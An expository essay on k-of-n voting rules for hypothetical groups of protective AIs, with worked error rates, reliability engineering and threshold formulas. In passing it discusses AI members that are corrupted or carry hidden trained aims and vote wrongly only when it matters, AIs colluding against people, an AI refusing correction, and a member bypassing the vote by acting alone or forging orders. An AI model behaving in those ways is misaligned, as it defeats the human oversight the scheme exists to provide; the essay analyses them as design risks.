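# k-of-n voting among protective AIs: false alarms, missed threats and speed of response

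## Protective AIs that vote before acting

A k-of-n voting rule lets a group of n members take an action only if at least k of them vote for it. Juries use rules of this kind, and so do the automatic shutdown systems of nuclear reactors, where several sensors have to agree before the reactor stops. The same rule could govern a group of advanced AI systems that guard humanity against catastrophe, though nobody has built such a group. Each member, called a protective AI, would look for signs of a catastrophic threat and vote on protective actions, which are interventions that aim to stop a catastrophe but may do great harm if they are based on a mistake.

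When a group of protective AIs votes before acting, one member's error or corruption need not decide the outcome. A single guardian would be simpler, but its mistakes would take effect directly, and anyone who corrupted it would control all of its powers. How much protection the vote gives depends on k, the number of votes required to act. A higher k prevents more mistaken interventions but also more necessary ones, and it usually slows the response because more members have to reach the same conclusion.

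### One guardian or several

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) sorted proposals for keeping every AI on Earth harmless by the number of AI systems that would eventually exist. In some proposals, nobody builds advanced AI. In the "One AI" proposals, the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, prevents the creation of any other. In the "Net of AIs" proposals, many systems balance and police each other. A last group of proposals makes humans part of the AI. The debate over protective AIs is between the "One AI" and "Net of AIs" proposals.

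Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, made a detailed case for a single guardian. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He reasoned that nobody can practicably halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people are losing the ability to monitor the danger. He also argued that a nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI with reliably good effects, and that it would give people more time without imposing a permanent halt, which he thought undesirable. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a guardian that holds back superhuman AI permanently. Critics asked him what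 would happen if the designers specified the goals imprecisely and the system then refused correction. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He proposed adding a goal that the system stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals, but conceded that it might misread that one too. Every safeguard on his list is part of the system whose judgement is in doubt.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could be one, and so could a superintelligent machine. A singleton can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may never solve. Bostrom also gave the objection that "All the eggs are in one basket": if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization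 goes bad, with no rival state left to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. His definition allows a singleton to contain many independent agents, so five AIs whose joint vote nobody could override would form one. Voting would protect against a bad member of the group, but much less against the whole group going bad.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. He therefore proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in many democracies, which would build defensive AIs and share their progress with each other in confidence. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several good ones of at least equal capability. Bengio's political argument for the network includes the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. He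 wrote that dictators might act faster, but their conviction that they are right leads them to bad decisions, whereas democratic decision-making weighs several interpretations before settling on one.

Eric Drexler went further and argued that the individual systems need not be trustworthy. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of a report he published in 2019, competing AIs propose and criticise plans, people choose among the plans, and other AIs carry out and monitor the work. Drexler answers the familiar objection that systems more capable than people would collude against them by arguing that designers can control the conditions collusion depends on. In his account, collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly, but hard among many diverse systems with narrow channels between them, especially where a single defector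 can spoil the scheme. This answer is reasonable for the question-answering systems he had in mind. It fits a standing panel of protective AIs less well, because such a panel would be small, would probably share information about each threat, and would decide one case after another for years.

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the novelist David Brin wanted AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with an identity tied to specific hardware, and to earn rewards for reporting each other's misdeeds. He argued that soon only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating, but admitted that he did not know whether the scheme would work. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) describes a system closer to voting, in which a consortium of AIs check each other in real time and need consensus to keep their access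 to critical algorithms. It argues that an aberrant version is more likely to emerge where there is only one AI.

Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), called the choice between one system and many a dilemma, because a single system would have absolute power over humanity, which people would be tempted to abuse, while the interactions among several are too hard to predict for anyone to be confident they will help. A voting rule is one way to make those interactions more predictable. It differs from the balance of power among AIs that Bengio and Brin describe, because it is a procedure for deciding a single urgent case on which the guardians disagree.

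### The rule and its two errors

Suppose hospitals in one city report patients with an unfamiliar virus. A nearby research laboratory has worked on related strains, and there are signs that it may be releasing an engineered pathogen. Five protective AIs examine the evidence, and each votes on whether to shut the laboratory down.

The group can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it acts although no threat warrants the action. For example, it might shut down the laboratory when the virus came from animals, and so stop the only team that could have made a vaccine quickly. A missed threat occurs when the group does not act although the action was needed, so the laboratory stays open and the release continues.

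Each member has a detection rate, d, which is the probability that it votes to act when the threat is real, and a false-alarm rate, f, which is the probability that it votes to act when there is no threat. An AI with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would vote for a shutdown in nine out of ten real releases and in one out of twenty cases with no release. Both rates are needed to judge a member, since an AI that always votes for a shutdown has d = 1 but also f = 1. The group's false-alarm rate differs from the member's, because one AI's mistaken vote causes a shutdown only if at least k − 1 others also vote for it.

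Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study the same problem in committees that approve or reject proposals. A good proposal corresponds to a shutdown that the threat justifies, and a bad one to a shutdown without cause. They count a member as informative only if it approves good proposals more often than bad ones, which here means that d is larger than f. They credit the economists Sah and Stiglitz with the basic tradeoff, in which unanimity lets through fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones, and a permissive rule does the opposite. This happens because any set of votes that meets a threshold of four also meets a threshold of three, so raising the threshold can only prevent actions, whether mistaken or necessary.

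### Votes, objections and the default

People often describe such a rule from the other side, as a right to object. Suppose the laboratory closes unless at least m of the AIs object. If every member votes either for or against, the number of objections is n minus the number of votes in favour. The shutdown goes ahead when there are at most m − 1 objections, and therefore when at least n − (m − 1) members vote for it. "Act unless m members object" is thus the k-of-n rule with

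k = n − m + 1.

For the five AIs in the laboratory case this gives:

| Objections that block the shutdown (m) | Votes needed for the shutdown (k) | Dissenters the rule tolerates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | unanimity: every member has a veto |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | all but one must agree |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | simple majority |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | any two members can act |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | any single member can act |

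Giving each AI a veto over the shutdown, even as an addition to another voting rule, amounts to requiring unanimity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building systems of AI agents, states that with a quorum of k, up to n − k agents can fail or disagree without blocking the decision. Under unanimity k equals n, so any one agent can block it. A veto and a unanimity rule are equivalent only when everyone votes, because a silent member counts against the shutdown under a unanimity rule and in favour of it under a veto rule.

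If too few of the five AIs vote to close the laboratory, it stays open, and a real release goes on infecting people. A high threshold favors whatever happens by default. At k = 4, two objecting members are enough to keep the laboratory open. If the laboratory instead closed automatically at the first credible alert and reopened only when four of the five AIs voted to reopen it, two members would be enough to keep it closed. The same threshold guards against false alarms in the first arrangement and against missed threats in the second, so whether a high threshold is cautious depends on what happens when the vote fails.

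Current software handles failed votes in different ways. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* returns no decision when no option reaches the quorum, so the rest of the system must determine what happens next. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a rule with three outcomes for AI evaluators voting on proposed infrastructure changes. The system rejects a change if any evaluator with veto power rejects it or if rejections reach a set threshold. Otherwise, it approves the change if approvals reach their own threshold and escalates it if they don't. If five evaluators without vetoes voted on closing the laboratory, with thresholds of four approvals and three rejections, a vote of four to one in favour would close it and a vote of three to two against would leave it open. A vote of three to two in favour would pass the case to someone else, such as a human reviewer.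 The system would still need a default, because the laboratory must be either open or closed while the reviewer decides.

### Why members disagree

Five AIs that examine the same laboratory may split three to two, and what the split means depends on its cause. The most innocent cause is noisy evidence. One AI may rely on hospital admissions, another on genetic sequences of the virus and another on the laboratory's access records, all of them incomplete. All five want the same outcome, and those on one side of the vote are wrong. In this case d and f describe the members well, and more votes can help if they carry separate information, which they may not. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) deals with AI agents that must collect a set number of approvals before they make high-impact software changes, such as removing database replicas or altering network security policies. It warns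 that apparently diverse reviewers often agree for the same wrong reason. If all five protective AIs trusted one faulty sequencing result, a unanimous vote would be little more informative than a single vote.

Members may also agree about the evidence but value the outcomes differently. Suppose that all five put the probability of a release at 30 per cent. An AI that serves the laboratory's country may give great weight to the damage from a shutdown, while one that serves a neighbouring country may give more weight to the epidemic. They vote against each other, though neither is mistaken about the facts. Hibbard expected such disagreements among AI systems that serve different interests, and thought the systems might have to negotiate shared values much as human political institutions do. Better sensors would not settle such a dispute. The members would even disagree about what counts as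 a false alarm, because whether a threat warrants the shutdown depends on whose losses count.

A member may also be corrupted, either because an attacker controls it or because it acquired aims in training that its builders never intended and have not noticed. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) separates honest agents from "Byzantine" ones, a computer science term that the experiment's instructions explain as meaning malicious. The agents have to settle on a single number, and the game stops when 66% of them vote to stop. In one version of the instructions, only the honest agents have to agree on the number for the game to succeed. Fixed values of d and f describe a corrupted member poorly, because it may vote correctly for years and then wrongly on the one occasion that matters to whoever controls it. At k = 1 such a member could close the laboratory alone, and at k = 5 it could keep the laboratory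 open alone.

When only one AI objects to the shutdown, it may be the only one that has read the sequencing data properly, it may give more weight to the harm of closure than the others do, or an attacker may control it. Its vote counts the same in all three cases.

### Evidence in the absence of real cases

There are no protective AIs to observe, so claims about them have to rest on mathematics and on comparisons with other systems. Mathematics can show what a voting threshold does given the members' detection and false-alarm rates and how much their errors coincide, but those numbers have to come from elsewhere. Engineers have experience with redundant safety equipment, including cases in which one cause disabled several components together, but valves and sensors have no aims. Juries and councils with veto holders are a closer comparison in that respect, because their members have aims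 and sometimes hide them. However, people deliberate at a very different pace from software, so these groups are a poor guide to how long a vote among AIs would take.

Today's language models are the substitute most similar to protective AIs. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of question with known answers, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. Because the answers are known, researchers can count both kinds of error directly, which nobody can do for catastrophes that have not happened. However, the questions are ordinary ones. A model checking a short program faces no one who has spent months preparing evidence to mislead it, as the operators of a clandestine pathogen programme might, so its error rates may be a poor estimate of how it would vote on such a programme.

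## How the threshold trades false alarms against missed threats

Suppose the five protective AIs in the laboratory case all have the same detection rate d and the same false-alarm rate f. Suppose also that their votes are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether there is a release, one AI's vote gives no information about another's. Real systems probably don't meet this assumption, but it isolates the effect of the threshold.

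If there is no release, the probability that j particular AIs vote for a shutdown and the other n − j vote against it is fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) ways to pick those j AIs. The group closes the laboratory whenever j is at least k, so its false-alarm rate is

Σ C(n, j) fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from k to n.

If there is a release, the group misses it when fewer than k members vote for the shutdown. Its missed-threat rate is

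Σ C(n, j) dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to k − 1.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same binomial formula for a committee that accepts a project when k of its n members approve. For five AIs with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it gives these rates:

| Votes needed (k) | False alarms, as a share of cases without a release | Missed threats, as a share of real releases |
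|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| One AI deciding alone | 10% | 10% |

With a threshold of three, a group of five AIs makes each error about one twelfth as often as a single AI. Thresholds of two and four also reduce both errors, but two only slightly reduces false alarms and four only slightly reduces missed releases. At k = 1 the group raises far more false alarms than a single AI, and at k = 5 it misses far more releases. Each member catches 90% of releases, but at k = 5 the group misses 41% because all five must catch the same release, and 0.9⁵ is only 0.59. In a thousand scares with innocent causes, the group would close about 410 laboratories at k = 1, 81 at k = 2 and 9 at k = 3.

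Raising the threshold from k to k+1 votes changes the outcome only when exactly k members vote to act. Going from three votes to four blocks shutdowns with exactly three supporters, which lowers the false alarm rate by 0.8 percentage points and raises the missed threat rate by 7.3 points. The best threshold depends on how common real releases are and how much harm each type of error does.

The second and third columns mirror each other because d and 1 − f are equal here. If each AI is instead very reluctant to vote for a shutdown, with d = 0.5 and f = 0.01, a majority rule misses half of all releases, just as one AI would. A threshold of two misses 19%, and its false-alarm rate is still only 0.1%. In general, when k is between 2 and n − 1, there is a crossover probability that depends on k. If each member's chance of voting for a shutdown is below it, the group is less likely to trigger one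 than a single member is to vote for it, and if the chance is above it, the group is more likely to. For five members, the crossover is about 13% when k = 2, 50% when k = 3 and about 87% when k = 4. A group has both fewer false alarms and fewer missed releases than a single member only if f is below the crossover and d is above it. Under a four-of-five rule, members that each detect 85% of releases would together miss 16.5%, slightly more than the 15% each would miss alone.

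The AIs will not all be equally accurate, and the effect of that also depends on the threshold. *The Reliability of K Out of N Systems* (Boland and Proschan, 1983) compares systems whose independent components have the same average reliability but differ in how evenly it is spread. The effect of a less even spread depends on whether the components' reliabilities are all above or all below (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is one half for a three-of-five rule. Under that rule, making the rates more unequal around the same average raises the group's detection rate if every AI's detection rate is above one half, and lowers the group's false-alarm rate if every AI's false-alarm rate is below one half. For example, three AIs that detect 98% of releases and two that detect 78% average 90%, and a majority vote among them misses 0.33% of releases, compared with 0.86% for five AIs that each detect 90%. Under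 unanimity, the uneven group misses 43% and the equal group 41%, because every shutdown then needs the votes of the two weaker AIs.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable relays

Engineers worked on this problem in relays decades before anyone applied it to AI. A relay is an electrically controlled switch. It can fail open, blocking current it should pass, or fail closed, passing current it should block. If current stands for a shutdown order, failing open is like an AI missing a release, and failing closed is like an AI raising a false alarm.

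Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays, properly connected, can make a circuit as reliable as desired, however unreliable each relay is, provided the signal changes how often the relays close. If a relay closes equally often with and without the signal, its state gives no information about the signal, and no wiring can fix that.

The simplest circuits reduce one kind of error but increase the other. In series, current has to pass through every relay, so one relay stuck open blocks it. In parallel, current can pass through any relay, so one stuck closed lets it through. Under Boland and Proschan's definitions, a series system is n-of-n and a parallel system is 1-of-n. Adding relays in series therefore reduces false signals but increases missed ones, and adding them in parallel does the reverse.

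Combining series and parallel connections reduces both errors. One such network connects two pairs of relays in parallel, with the relays in each pair in series. If each relay closes with probability p, current passes with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². For relays that wrongly close 10% of the time and wrongly stay open 10% of the time, the network wrongly passes current 2.0% of the time and wrongly blocks it 3.6% of the time. Replacing each of the four relays with a copy of the whole network, for sixteen relays in total, lowers these errors to 0.08% and 0.5%. *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019) credits Moore and Shannon with this technique of composing a network with itself, and with the proof that repeating it makes the network significantly more reliable.

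The theorem is encouraging for a group of protective AIs, but it assumes plenty of relays that fail independently. Sixteen advanced AIs would cost far more than sixteen relays, and they might have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

The component that counts the AIs' votes and carries out the result can also fail. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) treats error as no less important to a machine's design than the intended logical structure. Shannon's review of that work, *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), explains that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote is not enough, because the components that take the vote are unreliable too. The designer would then need majority votes on the majority votes, and so on.

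Von Neumann found two solutions. One builds each part of a machine from three unreliable copies and some comparing devices, but it can only hold the error at a fixed level, and the number of components grows exponentially with the size of the original machine. The other replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and reads the signal from whether nearly all or very few of them are active. In Shannon's example, this reduces a majority circuit's error probability from 1 in 200 to 10⁻²⁰, but requires 60,000 components for every original one. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) studied a smaller arrangement of three identical computer modules and a majority circuit, and assessed how much reliability it loses when the voting circuits are imperfect.

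Errors in counting the five AIs' votes matter most at the thresholds that seem safest against false alarms. Suppose the software that tallies the votes gives the wrong result once in a thousand cases. If all five votes are required, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, with nearly all the false alarms due to the software. Moving from four votes to five would then reduce false alarms only from 0.15% to 0.10%, while missed threats would still rise from about 8% to 41%.

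### Voting in industrial safety systems

Chemical plants and power stations use voting to decide when equipment should shut down automatically. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, sensors signal the system to stop the process. Engineers call a missed threat a failure on demand, in which the system does not stop the process when it should, and a false alarm a spurious trip, in which it stops the process for no reason. Unlike the AIs in the table, which judge each case afresh, a sensor can develop a fault and keep it until somebody repairs it.

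The probability of a failure on demand therefore depends on how often technicians test the sensors. Let λ be the rate per year at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would keep it silent in an emergency, and let τ be the time in years between tests. At time t after a test, a sensor has such a fault with probability about λt, if λt is small. The average over the interval is λτ/2 for a single sensor. A one-of-two system fails only if both sensors are faulty, which has probability (λt)² at time t and (λτ)²/3 on average. A two-of-two system fails if either sensor is faulty, so its average is λτ. A two-of-three system fails if both sensors in any of the three pairs are faulty, which gives 3(λt)² at time t and (λτ)² on average.

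Suppose each sensor gives s false signals per year, and each false signal stays on until the sensor is repaired, which takes r years. A one-of-two system trips spuriously at every false signal from either sensor, or 2s times a year. A two-of-two system does so only if the other sensor also gives a false signal before the first is repaired, which happens about 2s × sr = 2s²r times a year. With two-of-three voting, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the other two can follow, so the rate is 3s × 2sr = 6s²r.

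As an example, suppose that each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and gives a false signal once in 10 years. Technicians test the sensors annually, and a repair takes about four days. Then λ = 0.02, τ = 1, s = 0.1 and r = 0.01:

| Voting rule | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 1% | 10 years |
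| One-of-two | 0.013% | 5 years |
| Two-of-two | 2% | 5,000 years |
| Two-of-three | 0.04% | about 1,700 years |

A plant could accept one-of-two voting if a missed emergency would kill people and a shutdown costs little. If a shutdown is expensive or dangerous, two-of-three voting is attractive. In this example, it fails on demand three times as often as one-of-two voting, but still far less often than a single sensor, and it almost eliminates spurious trips. Two-of-two voting makes sense mainly where a spurious trip is the greater worry. The low failure rates calculated for multiple sensors all assume that faults are independent. The real rates would be much higher if a common-cause failure disabled several sensors together.

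Frequent testing also helps a redundant system more than a single sensor. Halving the interval between tests halves a single sensor's probability of failure on demand, but cuts a two-of-three system's to a quarter. The equivalent for protective AIs would be regular trials on simulated threats. These could find a member whose detection rate has fallen since the last trial, but not a corrupted one that fails only when the threat is real.

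### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists reached the same rules by studying how organizations choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of arranging decision-makers who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of several independent decision-makers approves it. A market economy is a polyarchy because an idea that one firm rejects may still find support at another, whereas a rejection is final if a single agency decides. The paper compares hierarchies to electrical components connected in series and polyarchies to components connected in parallel.

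If two decision-makers each independently approve a project with probability p, a hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability p², and a polyarchy, which needs only one, accepts it with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy is therefore more likely to accept any project, good or bad, by 2p(1 − p). Each decision-maker approves a good project with probability d and a bad one with a lower probability f. When good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better if d + f is less than 1, and the hierarchy does better if it is more than 1.

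The condition means that the more readily members vote to act, the higher the threshold should be. Take two AIs that rarely vote for a shutdown, with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1. If either can order one, they catch 91% of releases and raise false alarms in 19% of the other cases. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 1% but also cuts detections to 49%. With two AIs that readily vote for a shutdown, with d = 0.95 and f = 0.3, letting either act catches almost every release but closes the laboratory in 51% of the cases without a release. Requiring both still catches 90% and cuts false alarms to 9%. A designer who has trained each AI to be very cautious about voting to act may therefore be adding the same caution twice by also setting a high threshold.

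Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper on committees shows that if a committee grows while k stays the same, it accepts more projects, both good and bad. With the rates in the five-member table, a two-vote rule produces false alarms in 8.1% of cases without a release when there are five protective AIs, and in 26% when there are ten. If a treaty specified "two votes", a response would become much easier to trigger as more countries added their own AIs.

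Both papers assume that members want the same outcome and pass on only a yes or a no. Sah and Stiglitz justified the yes-or-no limit on the grounds that people find it hard to share everything they know. Protective AIs could probably share their evidence more easily, which would improve each member's judgement but also make the judgements less independent.

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) examines both kinds of error at a real agency, NASA. It expands the political scientist Martin Landau's work on the value of redundancy in public administration into a theory of organisational reliability. Heimann applies the theory to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back one that would have flown safely,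 which costs money and delays other missions.

If every office has to approve a launch, the rule is unanimity for launching and k = 1 for holding back. Heimann's case shows that a real organisation has to manage both errors through its structure, and that counting only accidents overlooks launches held back unnecessarily. The case cannot be used to estimate d or f. Challenger was one accident, and NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster rockets and changed its procedures afterwards, so a better record after 1986 would not show how much its structure had contributed. Nor can anyone tell whether most of the launches NASA held back would have ended safely. People reviewing the decisions of protective AIs would face the same difficulty, since a laboratory that closes in time may leave little evidence of what it would have released.

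### The unilateralist's curse

At k = 1 the false-alarm formula reduces to 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the probability that at least one member makes a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this expression for cases where each of several well-meaning agents can act alone. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that it would do more good than harm and releases them, and the temperature falls for everyone.

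They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Each agent in their model is unselfish and estimates an action's value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. It acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts by mistake 16% of the time. The probability that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. Bostrom and colleagues also described the opposite case, in which any agent can block an action, so the most pessimistic estimate decides. This is the k = n case, and the symmetry explains why the two ends of the five-member table have the same 41% in opposite columns.

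One remedy they considered was a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate instead of the highest. With five agents and a true value of −1, it cuts the probability of a mistaken action from 58% to 3%. In their simulation, voting did nearly as well as agents who knew the true value. Agents who cannot communicate can also correct for the curse by asking what their estimate would mean if everyone else had decided against acting. In a version of the model where true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. The online reply *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that agents can make this correction, and objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects agents of every kind. The correction is less robust than a vote because each agent must know roughly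 how many others there are and how they reason.

Another objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most others with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it is not at all clear whether following their advice would have made history go better. Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes that concession central to its case. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount. The objection is somewhat persuasive for disclosing information, but much less so for forcibly closing a laboratory. A group of protective AIs could let any member publish its reasons for alarm and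 still require several votes for a shutdown, although some disclosures, such as the details of a pathogen, could do serious harm.

Voting removes the unilateralist's curse only if members cannot act without the group's approval. Bostrom and colleagues imagined five countries voting on a climate project when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. Suppose the five protective AIs have agreed on a four-of-five rule, but each can close the laboratory by itself and does so whenever it judges a shutdown necessary. The false-alarm rate is then 41% instead of 0.046%. If only one member acts this way, the rate is still 10%, the same as for one AI deciding alone, because that member's mistakes take effect whether or not the others agree.

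The laboratory's locks and power supply would therefore have to respond only to a command that four members had approved. Even that would not be enough if one AI could cause a shutdown another way, for instance by sending the police a forged court order. The effective threshold for a shutdown is the smallest number of members that can cause one by any available means.

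## Choosing the threshold from the odds and the costs

Suppose the five protective AIs can close the laboratory only by a vote. The number of votes the designers should require depends on the members' error rates, the prior probability of a release, and how much worse one error is than the other. Sah and Stiglitz combined the last two in one parameter, β, which can be called the weighted odds. It equals the odds that there is no threat, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed threat. If one case in ten is a real release, the odds against a release are 9 to 1. If a mistaken shutdown also does a third as much harm as a missed release, β is 9 × 1/3 = 3.

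The cost of an error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been after the right decision. If a shutdown could no longer contain a release, the cost of missing that release is therefore close to zero, even if it kills many people.

### How much evidence a vote contains

Suppose j of the n AIs vote to close the laboratory and the rest vote against. The likelihood ratio of this result is its probability if there is a release, divided by its probability if there is none. When the votes are conditionally independent, it is

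L(j) = (d/f)ʲ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Multiplying the odds of a release before the vote by L(j) gives the odds after it. Closing the laboratory has the lower expected cost when the new odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed threat, exceed the cost of a false alarm, which rearranges to L(j) > β. Since d is larger than f, every additional vote for closure raises L(j), so the best rule is to close the laboratory when the votes reach a threshold, the smallest j for which L(j) is at least β.

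For AIs with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, each vote for closure multiplies the odds of a release by 9 and each vote against divides them by 9. A three-to-two vote therefore shifts the odds exactly as much as the vote of one AI deciding alone. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each number of votes for closure and the values of β for which that number is the best threshold.

| Votes for closure | Likelihood ratio | Best threshold when β is |
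|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/729 | between 1/59,049 and 1/729 |
| 2 | 1/9 | between 1/729 and 1/9 |
| 3 | 9 | between 1/9 and 9 |
| 4 | 729 | between 9 and 729 |
| 5 | 59,049 | between 729 and 59,049 |

However the five AIs vote, the group should close the laboratory if the ratio is below 1/59,049 and leave it open if the ratio is above 59,049.

The error rates for the same five AIs give the same boundaries. Going from three required votes to four raises the missed-threat rate nine times as much as it lowers the false-alarm rate, so the change is worthwhile only if β is more than 9.

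Low thresholds make sense where acting by mistake does little harm. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* gives the example of predator detection, where the reaction of a few animals may make the whole group flee. The group wastes some energy if it flees unnecessarily, but animals can die if it misses a predator.

### Sah's formula

Sah and Stiglitz described the best threshold only through inequalities that it must satisfy. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved for it directly. The best threshold k* is the smallest whole number at or above

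K = [ln β + n ln((1 − f)/(1 − d))] / ln[d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d))].

If K is a whole number, thresholds of K and K + 1 have the same expected cost. For the five AIs, the formula reduces to K = 2.5 + ln β/ln 81. With β = 1, K is 2.5 and the best threshold is three. With β = 9, K is 3, so thresholds of three and four are equally good.

Sah let k run from 0 to n, which leaves out a group that never acts. Sah and Stiglitz also excluded that case, by assuming that some rule would make the committee profitable. This case matters a great deal for protective AIs, because the group should not have the power to act at all if β exceeds the likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote. For example, a unanimous vote among five weaker AIs with d = 0.7 and f = 0.3 has a likelihood ratio of only 69. If β were 999, at least nine such AIs would have to agree before a shutdown was worth its risk.

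The formula also shows how the threshold should change as the group grows. Sah proved that each additional member raises K by more than f but less than d, and by exactly half a vote if members make both errors equally often. With β = 999 and the original error rates, a group of five should require all five votes, a group of nine should require seven, and a group of 101 should require 53. A treaty that required four-fifths of the votes would be too lenient for the group of five and far too strict for the group of 101. In a large group, the best share of votes depends almost entirely on d and f, because even a small difference in the share amounts to many votes' worth of evidence.

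### Rare threats and repeated reviews

Most scares about new viruses have innocent causes. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real release and both errors are equally bad. Then β is 999, and the best threshold is unanimity. A three-to-two vote for closure raises the probability of a release from 0.1% to only 0.9%, and a four-to-one vote raises it to 42%. Only a unanimous vote, which raises it to 98%, makes a release more likely than not.

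If a missed release is a thousand times as bad as a mistaken shutdown, β falls to 0.999 and a majority is enough. A 0.9% chance of a release then justifies closing the laboratory, since closing it is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%. The following table shows the total loss each threshold would produce over a million cases, a thousand of them real releases, measured in mistaken shutdowns.

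| Votes needed (k) | False alarms | Missed releases | Total cost if both errors cost the same | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 409,100 | 0.01 | 409,100 | 409,110 |
| 2 | 81,379 | 0.46 | 81,379 | 81,839 |
| 3 | 8,551 | 8.6 | 8,560 | 17,111 |
| 4 | 460 | 81 | 541 | 81,920 |
| 5 | 10 | 410 | 420 | 409,520 |

Designers might require unanimity because they think a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is actually a thousand times worse, the expected loss under unanimity is about 24 times what it would be under majority rule.

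Even a small error rate per case can also make at least one error almost certain over many cases. In 1,000 reviews without a threat, the group would raise an average of about 8.6 false alarms if it required three votes, 0.46 with four and 0.01 with five. The chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 100%, 37% and 1% respectively. Misses accumulate too. Over ten real releases, the chance of catching every one is 92% with three votes, 43% with four and 0.5% with five.

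The best k is the same however many reviews the AIs carry out, because ten times as many reviews bring ten times as many errors of each kind and leave β unchanged. Both would change if the errors affected each other. For example, governments might disconnect the AIs after a third mistaken shutdown, and the cost of that shutdown would then include later releases that nobody was watching for.

The designers should calculate β from the base rate among the cases that reach a vote. An unfamiliar virus near a laboratory that studies related strains is much more suspicious than an average outbreak. If one such case in ten is a release, and a false alarm and a missed release are equally harmful, β is 9 instead of 999. But the designers must avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they raise the starting odds because of the laboratory's location, the AIs should not also vote for closure for that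 reason.

### Errors that nobody could reverse

The costs are hardest to set when an error could destroy humanity. The calculation breaks down if such an error is given an infinite cost. If only a missed threat has infinite cost, β is zero and the group should close every laboratory without a vote. If only a false alarm has infinite cost, the group should never act. If both do, the ratio is undefined.

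A workable alternative is to compare how likely each error is to end humanity. Suppose a missed release has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, and a mistaken shutdown has a one-in-10,000 chance, perhaps because it starts a war with the laboratory's government. If nothing else matters by comparison, a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. With one real release per thousand cases, β is again about 1 and a majority is the best rule.

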